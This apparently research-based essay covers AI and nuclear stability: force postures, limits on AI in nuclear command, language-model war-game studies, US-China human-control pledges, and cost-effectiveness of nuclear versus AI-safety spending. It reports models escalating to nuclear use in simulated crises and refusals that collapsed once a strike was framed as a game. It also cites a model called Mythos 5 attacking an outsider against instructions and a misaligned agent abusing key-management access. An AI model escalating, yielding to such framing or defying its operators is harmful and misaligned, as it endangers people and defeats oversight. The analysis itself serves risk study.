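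Nuclear forces change slowly by comparison. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. In *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the research would have made a century's worth of progress, and the last of the new American missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol.

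If progress is this fast, measures that a state can reverse in days are safer than those that take decades to undo. A government that scrapped its submarines could not replace them in time if a rival made a breakthrough. Even a government that kept a huge arsenal could not rely on building more weapons to protect itself, and would need cheaper and faster protection, such as decoys and independent ways to communicate.

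Winter-Levy pointed out that rivals would get no warning of some breakthroughs. They would notice thousands of new sensors in the ocean or interceptors in space, but they might not notice an AI that got more out of intelligence the United States already collects.

Cotton-Barratt proposes mostly political remedies, such as helping leaders understand the situation and preparing agreements to share the power and wealth that AI brings, so that a state that falls behind always has a better option than war. Cutting or de-alerting nuclear forces would not solve this problem, but it could reduce the damage if diplomacy failed.

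### Would leaders take more risks?

People sometimes respond to a safety measure by behaving less carefully. A leader who wants something from a rival, such as territory, has to weigh it against the chance of a nuclear war and the harm it would cause. Making nuclear war less likely or less destructive makes aggressive policies less risky, so leaders may choose them more often.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a simple model of this decision for a leader considering a first strike. The strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning is greater than:

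V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the cost of attacking. If I is small, halving D roughly halves V*, so a less valuable prize is enough to tempt the leader.

Making the enemy's weapons easier to destroy has a much larger effect. If I is zero, V* equals D when the strike has a 50% chance of success, but only a ninth of D when the chance is 90%. Cuts are therefore much less dangerous if the remaining weapons are well hidden.

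Winter-Levy explained that US policy has long been to threaten an enemy's nuclear forces so that fewer weapons could hit American cities. Supporters of this policy see a big difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and think that limiting the damage makes American threats more believable. Most academics who study the question disagree, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would be devastating.

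Some leaders have been closer to the academics' view. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought the prospect of even one nuclear weapon hitting the United States was close to an absolute deterrent. If they were right, a leader who faced hundreds of warheads instead of thousands would hardly behave differently.

Leaders may respond more to the chance of war than to how large the war would be. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union backed down after American tanks confronted Soviet tanks and the United States revealed that it knew it had the stronger nuclear force. Historians disagree about which mattered more, but both would have made Soviet leaders more worried that pressing on would lead to war.

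The argument fails when no leader chose to take the risk. If a faulty AI reports an attack or a hacker launches a missile, having fewer warheads ready to fire saves lives, and how safe a leader feels doesn't affect what the hacker does. Armed forces also don't always follow their leaders' plans. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow.

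Leaders would have to take far more risks to cancel the benefit of arms cuts. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is 1%, half from accidents and half from deliberate risk-taking, and that arms cuts halve the number of deaths in any war. Expected deaths would return to their old level only if the risk from deliberate risk-taking tripled, from 0.5% to 1.5%. A smaller increase could still do some harm, because bolder leaders would cause more crises, and officials are more likely to believe a faked attack during a crisis.

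### Which changes hold up?

The next table applies these arguments to American forces. The answers would be different for a country with fewer submarines or none.

| Change | Could the United States still retaliate after an attack? | Would it still restrain a state with better AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra steps at silos and independent checks on warnings | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer warheads on each missile | Yes; an attacker has just as many targets | Yes, unless missile defence becomes much cheaper |
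| Silo missiles off high alert | Yes, from submarines | Yes |
| Reserve warheads dismantled | Yes | Yes, but it loses its quickest way to rebuild |
| Silo missiles retired | Yes, unless an attacker can find the submarines | Probably |
| Submarines off high alert | Probably, but an attacker has longer to hunt for them | Probably |
| All missile warheads in storage | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| A few dozen warheads in total | Doubtful if AI improves first strikes | Doubtful |

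Removing warheads from missiles is also unlikely to make leaders take more risks, since few would feel reassured while hundreds of warheads remained.

Taking silo-based missiles off alert is safer than taking submarine-based missiles off alert, because submarines that remain on alert could still retaliate if an attack destroyed the silos. If the submarines also needed one to three days to get ready, an attacker would no longer have to find them all within minutes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes the related point that attacks on command networks could delay retaliation and give the attacker more time to search. A cautious government could start with the silos and leave some submarines ready.

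The case for retiring the silos altogether is weaker than the danger of false alarms alone suggests, because the silos give an attacker many more targets to destroy. Aiming two warheads at each of the 400 silos would take 800 warheads, more than China has. Without the silos, American retaliation would depend mostly on submarines staying hidden, and a breakthrough in AI might make them easier to find. If the silo missiles were taken off alert instead, an attacker would still have to destroy all 400 silos.

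Smaller nuclear states have much less room for any of these changes. Britain relies entirely on submarines, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers all the nuclear states except the United States, Russia and China much easier to disarm. The smaller states could benefit more from decoys, safer communications and better checks on orders than from cutting their few weapons. The case for cuts is much stronger for Russia and the United States, which together hold more than four-fifths of the world's warheads.

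## What would keeping AI out of launch decisions add?

A government can also restrict what AI does inside nuclear command and control without changing its warheads. Even a small nuclear state could adopt such restrictions, because they do not reduce the number of weapons that would survive an attack. They mainly address the risk of an AI failing inside the warning or advisory chain, though some would also make leaders harder to deceive.

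The usual aim is to keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons, not out of nuclear command altogether. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on the American policy, says that people who sum it up as "no AI" in nuclear command get it badly wrong. McGuire expects AI to be very useful for early warning and wants to exclude it only from the launch decision. That decision is hard to separate from the rest of nuclear command, because it depends on the warning and advice a leader receives beforehand.

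### Where AI is already at work

Militaries already use AI in some parts of nuclear command, and the risk depends on what the AI does. Austin Long, a former official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ranked possible uses by risk in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 meeting.

Long considers maintenance and logistics among the safer uses of AI. AI can predict when a part will fail or keep track of software updates, and it might prevent human errors like those the US Air Force made in handling nuclear weapons in 2007.

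Intelligence analysis already depends on AI. The US agency that studies satellite images uses machine learning to sort them, because there are too many for people to look at. The armed forces use the results to choose nuclear and conventional targets. Long has seen no dangerous results so far, but *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) gives a more worrying example from the war against Iran, in which the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. On February 28 a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. It is not publicly known whether AI contributed to that error, but the case shows the harm that can result when armed forces act on unchecked intelligence.

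Early warning is also partly automated, and more AI is being developed for it. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for AI that would combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence. Long thinks the danger of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with the danger in the present system.

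AI advice to leaders is riskier. An American president has a binder, the "Black Book", to consult when making a nuclear decision. Long imagines putting it on a tablet, then linking it to databases, then adding software that guesses what the president wants to know, and finally letting the software recommend a course of action. Each step looks reasonable after the one before it, so a government could end up with an AI adviser without ever deciding to have one.

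For now, the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence and office work, War on the Rocks (2026) reports. Work on protecting nuclear command from hackers continues. But the separation between conventional and nuclear systems may not last. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that the Pentagon's strategy includes connecting nuclear command to a joint command system in which AI would organise and analyse incoming information. AI built for conventional war could then influence nuclear decisions.

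### What a person needs to be in control

According to ChinaTalk, the United States promised in 2022 that a human would take part in every step essential to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" is important because a president who orders a launch has little control if a machine has selected everything the president knows about the attack.

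People need time to control a launch decision, and AI could shorten or lengthen the time they have. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams asks what human control would mean if AI sped up a crisis so much that people had to rely on AI to keep up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* suggests that AI could also process warning data faster, which would give leaders longer to think. Leaders would benefit only if they used the extra minutes for checking instead of deciding sooner.

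A leader also needs information that does not all come through the same AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 ambiguous signals is a real attack, and that an AI detects every real attack but also raises a false alarm for one in 1,000 harmless signals. In 10,000 signals it would raise one true alarm and about ten false ones, so each alarm would have only a 9% chance of being real. If a separate system with the same error rate also raised an alarm, and its mistakes were independent, the chance would rise to 99%. If the other system shared the AI's data and made the same mistakes, the chance would still be 9%.

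There is reason to be careful about AI that merges satellite and radar data into one assessment. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* reports that Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned that such merging "may create false confidence" in the information reaching leaders. Officers would be better protected against this if they could still look at each sensor's data separately.

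Finally, people have to be able to say no. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of non-nuclear command systems, concludes that staff must keep the skills to challenge a machine's output and to work without it. An officer who has always relied on AI to interpret radar data is unlikely to manage without it during a ten-minute crisis. The procedure must also make refusal a real option. A person is hardly in control if, for example, a late answer counts as consent.

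### Reviews, limits, barriers and tests

A fail-safe review is a state's systematic check of its nuclear systems for ways they could be used by accident, by mistake or without authorization. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to carry out such reviews periodically and independently, and to update them for AI. Reviewers could once assume that equipment mostly behaved as designed and that engineers could test it adequately, but neither assumption is safe with AI.

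An updated review would have to begin by finding out where AI is in use, including in intelligence and cyber systems outside the nuclear command network. This is probably the review's greatest advantage, since a government cannot limit a use it does not know about. But the government can ignore the findings, and outsiders may never learn what they were. Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and that independent auditors check the tools' safeguards.

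Limits on what AI may do are more direct. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the United States keep launch authority away from AI and define narrow roles for any software that supports nuclear decisions. It also recommends "firebreaks", under which a tool approved for maintenance or image sorting could not move to a more sensitive job without new review, testing and permission. This would address the gradual shift from binder to adviser that Long describes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and managing the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* recommends against automating retaliation and describes fully autonomous nuclear weapons as highly risky.

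Some limits would mean giving up possible benefits. Long gives the example of an AI that reassigns targets when a missile fails at launch. It could make an attack more efficient, which might let a state deploy fewer weapons. But it would also be redesigning a nuclear attack already under way, and Long puts it near the dangerous end of the range.

Written limits may fail under pressure, so engineers could also build automatic barriers into the equipment. For instance, they could prevent an AI's output from raising the alert level unless people separately entered the change. Such barriers work even when events move too fast for officials to enforce a rule. An AI might still be allowed to flag an alarm that looked false, but a faulty or hacked system could dismiss a real attack. SIPRI lists such false negatives among the dangers of relying on AI. It would be safer for the AI's flag to trigger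 another check without cancelling the alarm.

Testing would have to cover the operators as well as the software. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. The federation therefore proposes a testing programme for nuclear uses that would look at false alarms, deliberate manipulation, changes in performance over time, and how well operators and AI work together.

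Tests can show that a system is unfit but not that it is safe enough. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* observes that no current simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command network in a real crisis. The most dangerous failures may come from several systems going wrong together, and testing each system separately would miss them.

### Payne's nuclear war games

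The best-known evidence on how AI might behave in a nuclear crisis comes from a King's College London study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

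In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not Payne's numerical scores for them, which went up to 1,000.

At least one side used nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, in every game, and both sides did in 95% of games. Payne also reports that 95% of games reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning smaller weapons used on the battlefield, and that 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. The next table shows how often each model reached these levels in its games.

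| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95% figure for tactical use may be too high because it appears to count every action that scored at least as high as tactical use, including some that were only threats. In one game, Claude said it threatened a strategic attack because this stayed "below actual nuclear use".

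All-out nuclear war happened three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one case. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a larger campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. A rule then replaced both choices with all-out war, because it was designed to imitate accidents by randomly making some of the models' actions more extreme.

None of the models used any of the eight options that involved making a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear action, such as a threat or a strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

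GPT-5.2 escalated much further and won more often in games with a deadline. Its median peak score rose from 175, about the level of nuclear posturing, to 900, and the share of its games in which it reached the tactical level rose from 17% to 100%. It lost all four of its matches against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Claude's peak scores hardly changed, but it won all six matches without a deadline and only two of six with one.

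Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. The result is still a warning for anyone who tests these systems, because someone who had tried GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it very restrained. A president facing a missile warning would have very little time to decide.

### What simulated crises can show

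The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a model that launched alone could win. A real leader who did that would expect retaliation. Some of the models' aggression may have been good strategy under these rules. No people played the same games for comparison.

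A much larger test found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, in many variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. When asked how far to escalate a crisis, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. The models threatened nuclear use in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

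GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so different models cannot fully explain the gap. Part of the gap arises because Payne counted whole games, which lasted almost 16 turns on average, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If each side had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon in each turn, and the turns were independent, at least one side would do so in about 47% of games. The rest is probably due to the rules, the rivalry and the way each crisis built up over many turns.

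Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' answers were often inconsistent. When the researchers asked each question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For another 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use at least once and a milder option at least once. An official who asked such a model for advice could get a different recommendation just by asking again. Consistency would not make the advice safe, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

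How a question is framed can also affect a model's response. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused when asked directly about launching a nuclear attack, but all nine took part once the researcher presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues add that some models in that research recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Militaries run exercises all the time, so a developer's safeguard that fails when the user calls the crisis a game would offer little protection there.

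These experiments are good evidence that current models are unreliable advisers, but poor evidence of how likely a real nuclear strike would be. A military would give a model its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues warn that each such system needs separate testing. People would also read the advice before anyone acted on it, and neither study measured how they would respond. Developers have since replaced the models with more capable ones, which may be better or worse advisers.

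### What the United States and China have promised

The idea of a formal promise is recent. McGuire recalls that Defense Department officials found it strange when he suggested one in mid-2021. The United States made the promise the following year, and Britain and France soon adopted versions of it.

Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that China joined the United States in affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024. The quotation is from the White House, and an official Chinese summary made the same point. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that getting the same sentence from both governments was a success but that he wouldn't call it an agreement. The sentence is narrower than the American promise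 of 2022 because it covers the decision but not the information used to make it.

The newest commitment is even vaguer. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". China's news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

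Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional as well as nuclear operations. But a human can be "involved" without being in control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would also have to decide what counts as a major operation.

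Checking such a promise would be much harder than counting missiles. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can show how much an AI influenced a general's recommendation. Lin (2025) also stresses this problem and recommends that states limit themselves. Each state has its own reasons to do so, because a mistaken launch would probably bring retaliation whether or not its rival had kept the same promise.

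### Which routes stay open

Banning AI from launch decisions would prevent the most extreme kind of failure, but it would change little if AI Frontiers is right that governments do not want to give AI that authority anyway. War on the Rocks similarly argues that avoiding a "Skynet", the fictional AI that takes over nuclear weapons, does little to prevent unintended launches. Limits on AI in warning and advice are therefore likely to matter more than such a ban.

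The ban might matter most in the states least likely to keep it. Long points out that the Soviet Union built Perimetr, its system for retaliating after its leaders were dead, partly because it had no clear line of succession and its civilian leaders did not trust the military. A ruler with the same problem today might like the idea of an AI that imitated the ruler's judgement. North Korea has not promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human control, and Israel is the only other nuclear state that hasn't.

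Better checks would also make a faked attack less convincing, but restrictions on AI inside the command network wouldn't protect against a forged video that reaches the president's phone.

These measures do little to reduce the danger that AI will upset the balance between states. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machist* describes growing American interest in "left of launch" operations, which would use AI to predict an enemy's missile launch and help prevent it. Even if a person approved every step of such an attack, as the promise of human control requires, the enemy would still have reason to fear losing its weapons and to fire them early.

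These rules would not stop an AI that breaks in without permission. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked an outsider even when instructed not to. Physical barriers would still work against such an AI because they do not depend on its obedience. Keeping AI tools out of a network also gives an intruder fewer ways in, and a fail-safe review might reveal an unapproved connection.

The harder case is a misaligned AI that a government has let into its systems. Long counts routine updates to cryptographic keys, which protect secret messages, among the low-risk jobs that AI agents could do. That is reasonable if the worst an agent can do is make a mistake, but much less so if the agent might be trying to gain power, because the job would give it access to some of the most sensitive equipment a state owns. A government that judges the risk of AI tools only by their intended jobs is relying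 on AI developers to have solved the alignment problem.

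## What does each option buy per dollar?

Safety research, nuclear safeguards and preparations for a famine reduce risk in such different ways that comparing them requires a common measure. A simple one is:

Risk removed per dollar = R × s × f × Δp ÷ C

R is the chance of the catastrophe, s is the share of that chance that the work could affect, and f is the fraction of that share that the work removes if it succeeds. Δp is how much the money raises the chance of success, and C is the cost. Δp is easy to forget, but it is zero, and the money is wasted, if governments would have adopted the policy anyway or will never adopt it.

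### What nuclear experts expect from $500 million

The best numbers for nuclear policy come from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The experts gave a median 5% chance, and the superforecasters 1%, that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

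Participants also judged how much each of six policies would reduce that risk and how likely governments were to adopt it. They then gave a new likelihood on the assumption that a non-profit had $500 million to spend on getting the policy adopted. For fail-safe reviews by every nuclear state, the median expert expected a 20% reduction in risk. The money would raise the chance of adoption from 15% to 30%. The benefit of $500 million is then:

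5% × 20% × 15 percentage points = 0.15 percentage points

The median superforecaster expected a 10% reduction and thought the money would raise the chance of adoption only from 7% to 10%. That gives 1% × 10% × 3 points, or 0.003 percentage points, a fiftieth of the experts' figure. Participants estimated each reduction as a share of the whole risk, so these numbers already include s.

The same calculation for all six policies gives the following reductions, in percentage points per $500 million.

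| Policy | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe reviews by all nuclear states | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| A secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear states | 0.125 | 0.012 |
| A joint risk assessment for AI in nuclear command, with a moratorium on high-risk uses | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| An end to the US president's sole authority to order a launch | 0.05 | 0.0003 |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by all nuclear states | 0.02 | 0.001 |
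| A treaty against making more material for bombs | 0.007 | 0.001 |

None of the six would remove a warhead or take a missile off alert. Smaller groups of participants judged policies for particular rivals, and some of those policies would limit forces. For example, India and Pakistan would agree to keep warheads apart from their ground-based missiles, and Russia and the United States would limit or ban intermediate-range missiles. The 25 experts who answered about a successor to New START expected the treaty to reduce the risk by 20%, and expected the money to raise the chance of a treaty from 20% to 25%. The expected reduction from the spending is therefore 0.05 percentage points, a third of the figure for fail-safe reviews. Williams and colleagues advise interpreting answers from such small groups cautiously. The survey is therefore much better evidence about reviews and hotlines than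 about the changes to forces that Aird favoured.

Multiplying medians is also a rough method, because the median answer to each question may come from a different person. When Williams and colleagues calculated the risk reduction from fail-safe reviews separately for each expert, the median was 0.5 percentage points, half the 1 point that 5% × 20% gives. The typical expert also thought funding would make adoption 1.5 times as likely, which would raise its probability from 15% to 22.5%, not 30%. With both changes, the benefit falls from 0.15 to about 0.04 percentage points. Using averages instead of medians might raise it again, because a quarter of the experts put the risk of catastrophe at 18.5% or more.

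Neither group has a tested record on questions like these. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' accuracy comes from predictions one to six months ahead. Experts with more years of experience expected the policies to help less. Most participants came from the United States, western Europe or South Asia. Very few came from Russia, China or the Koreas, whose governments would have to agree to several of these policies.

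Williams and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate cost-effectiveness, since rare wars that kill far more than 10 million people may account for most of the benefit. If every catastrophe killed exactly 10 million people, fail-safe reviews would save an expected 15,000 lives at about $33,000 each by the experts' estimates, or 300 lives at about $1.7 million each by the superforecasters' estimates. If the average toll were 100 million, the cost per life saved would be a tenth as much in both cases.

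### How much of that risk comes from AI?

The survey covers nuclear war from every cause, so the benefit against an AI-driven catastrophe is the total benefit multiplied by the share of the risk that AI creates. Nobody has measured this share, but two estimates suggest it could be around a fifth.

One estimate of AI's share of the risk comes from the survey's question about AI in nuclear command. The median expert thought the risk assessment and moratorium would reduce the total risk by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought 7%. If either is right, AI in nuclear command must account for at least that share of the risk, unless the policy also helps in some other way. The other estimate is based on Guest, who estimated that AI would increase the likelihood of nuclear war by 30%. AI would then account for 3 of every 13 points of risk, or 23%.

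The agreement between 20% and 23% is weaker than it looks. Guest attributed almost half of AI's effect to weaker second-strike capability, but the median survey participant thought that easier detection of missile submarines would not change the risk. Guest also left out misaligned AI that seeks power.

If AI accounts for 20% of the risk of nuclear catastrophe, spending $500 million on fail-safe reviews would reduce the AI-driven risk by 0.03 percentage points using the experts' estimates, or 0.0006 using the superforecasters'. This assumes that the reviews work equally well against AI and other dangers. They might work better than that against faulty warning software, but they would do little to reduce the danger from a state that feared losing its submarines.

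### Emergency food compared with AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) uses a model to compare AI safety directly with a way of limiting the harm from nuclear war, which is to prepare foods that people could produce with little sunlight. These include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar from plant fibre and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Money spent before a war would pay for research, pilot projects and plans to increase production quickly. The food would help in a nuclear winter whether an AI or a person had caused the war.

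The model measures how much of humanity's long-term potential each dollar protects, rather than how many lives it saves, because a collapse from which civilisation never recovered would also mean losing all the generations that might have followed. Many of the inputs are guesses, so the model uses a range for each one. A computer picks a value from every range, calculates the result and repeats this 32,000 times.

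Denkenberger and colleagues made two versions of the food calculation. One takes several inputs from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other uses the judgement of Anders Sandberg, a co-author. The next table gives the average value of each main input.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a full-scale war between Russia and the United States | 0.6% | 0.5% |
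| Share of humanity's potential that such a war would destroy | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| How long the preparation stays useful | 20 years | 75 years |
| Cost of the preparation | $80 million | $40 million |

The survey version counts only wars that start because one side wrongly believes it is under attack. Both versions include smaller food crises and deduct a little in case governments keep more weapons because they know a backup food supply exists.

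For AI safety, the model starts from a chance of about 5% that AI permanently destroys humanity's potential. Its assumptions include 500 safety researchers at work by the time dangerous AI arrives, each costing $6 million over a career, for a total of $3 billion. In the model, doubling this work would prevent another 3% of the bad outcomes. The first extra researcher does about 1.4 times as much good as the average researcher added by the doubling, and also attracts others to the field, which multiplies the effect by 2.3.

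From these averages, $500 million would pay for 83 more researchers, who would reduce the AI risk by:

83 × (3% ÷ 500) × 1.4 × 2.3 ≈ 1.6%

This is 1.6% of the risk, so a 5.4% chance of catastrophe would fall by about 0.09 percentage points.

Food did better in both versions. Each of the first dollars spent on food would do 400 times as much good as a dollar for AI safety in the survey version and 100 times as much in Sandberg's. After $100 million of spending on food, another dollar would do about six times as much good in the survey version and three or four times as much in Sandberg's. Denkenberger and colleagues were 98% and 99% confident that food was the better choice for the first dollars. They were 84% and 93% confident that it would still be better after $100 million, although the preprint's abstract gives 86% and 95%.

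These percentages are the share of simulations in which food came out ahead of AI safety. They do not include the chance that the model is wrong, which Denkenberger and colleagues consider a larger source of doubt. Their tests of which inputs mattered most covered only the food half of the model. If doubling the work on AI safety prevented 20% of the bad outcomes instead of 3%, and nothing else changed, AI safety would come out ahead after the first $100 million spent on food.

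### What the reviewers criticised

Denkenberger and some of the other authors had an interest in these numbers because they work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that promotes this kind of food research and could receive some of the money. ALLFED also ran the survey. It wrote to 32 researchers and got eight replies, four of them from people with ties to the charity. Two of the eight had co-written the paper.

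The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked three specialists to assess *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. They gave it overall scores of 40, 65 and 80 out of 100. The lowest came from Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, whose main objection was that the paper compares resilient foods with AI safety but never with doing nothing. Resilient foods could be mediocre value and still look excellent next to AI safety if AI safety were very poor value, and both could be a waste of money.

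Bates also found it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could prevent roughly 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. The estimate seemed to leave out the cost of spreading the knowledge and to depend on transport and supply chains surviving. Bates also criticised the paper for weighting benefits in the distant future the same as benefits today, and described Sandberg's version as just another survey with one respondent. Anca Hanea, who studies how to combine expert judgements, gave the highest score but noted that nobody had tested whether a differently structured model would give the same answer.

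In their reply, the authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They had wanted to attract new money to food research, not to take money from AI safety. Bates would have agreed with that aim. *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, the post announcing the reviews, quotes Bates as writing that "it would be premature to reallocate funding from AI Risk reduction" on the basis of this paper alone.

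The comparison depends heavily on the cost of preparation. If preparation cost ten times as much and did no more good, AI safety would do more per dollar than later spending on food in both versions. The advantage of the first dollars spent on food is harder to overturn, because some cheap steps, such as making sure governments know these foods exist, might do much of the good.

### Where the money goes now

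The model is also out of date. In 2022, Denkenberger and colleagues estimated spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest private funder, now spends that much every few days. The next table comes from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Year | AI safety, security and training | Biosecurity |
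|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million by September |

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, which together gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice, because some funders give to others on the list. They also leave out AI companies' and governments' own spending on safety.

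Private money for nuclear work is tiny by comparison. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, the largest remaining foundation in the field, has given just over $160 million in four decades, not adjusted for inflation. Coefficient Giving committed more than twice that to AI safety in August 2026 alone. The MacArthur Foundation, once a major funder, has left the field. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that $21.3 million of its final grants went to 28 organisations.

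In April 2025, Carnegie and several other funders responded to the decline by setting up a joint fund of $10.2 million, initially for two years, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming Relevance*. Its first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications, and 12 projects received a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the value of the promising proposals at over $68 million, so the joint fund covered less than 10% of that amount.

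This is a good reason to think that additional money for nuclear work would fund something useful, but it is not evidence of how much risk the unfunded projects would have removed. Nuclear safety is also much less neglected once government spending is counted, since some of the $79 billion that the United States plans to spend on command and warning systems will make accidents less likely. A foundation cannot match that, so its grants are most useful when they change how a government spends its own budget.

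AI safety may now be limited by a shortage of good projects. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) suggests that the field may be heading for a "funding shock" and asks how much money it could use well. Coefficient Giving has started Project Tailwind to encourage people to found new safety organisations. According to Manifund, it offers them from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

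Denkenberger and colleagues assume in their model that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total spent. If funders kept giving $1.85 billion a year for a decade, they would spend about six times the $3 billion in the model, so an extra dollar would do about a sixth as much good. But the incidents of 2026 showed that several serious alignment problems remain unsolved, so the model may underestimate the value of further work.

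Faster AI progress also weakens the case for food preparedness in this model. Denkenberger and colleagues expect advanced AI either to destroy humanity or to bring technology that makes such preparation unnecessary. Sandberg's version assumes the preparation stays useful for about 75 years. If advanced AI arrives in ten years, the preparation loses most of its benefit, and it falls behind AI safety after the first $100 million of spending on it.

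### How likely is each catastrophe?

The 2024 survey covered wars that kill more than 10 million people, but nearly everyone could survive a war of that size. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 169 forecasters estimated the chance of much worse outcomes by 2100. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years and extinction as a population below 5,000.

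| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons cause a catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |

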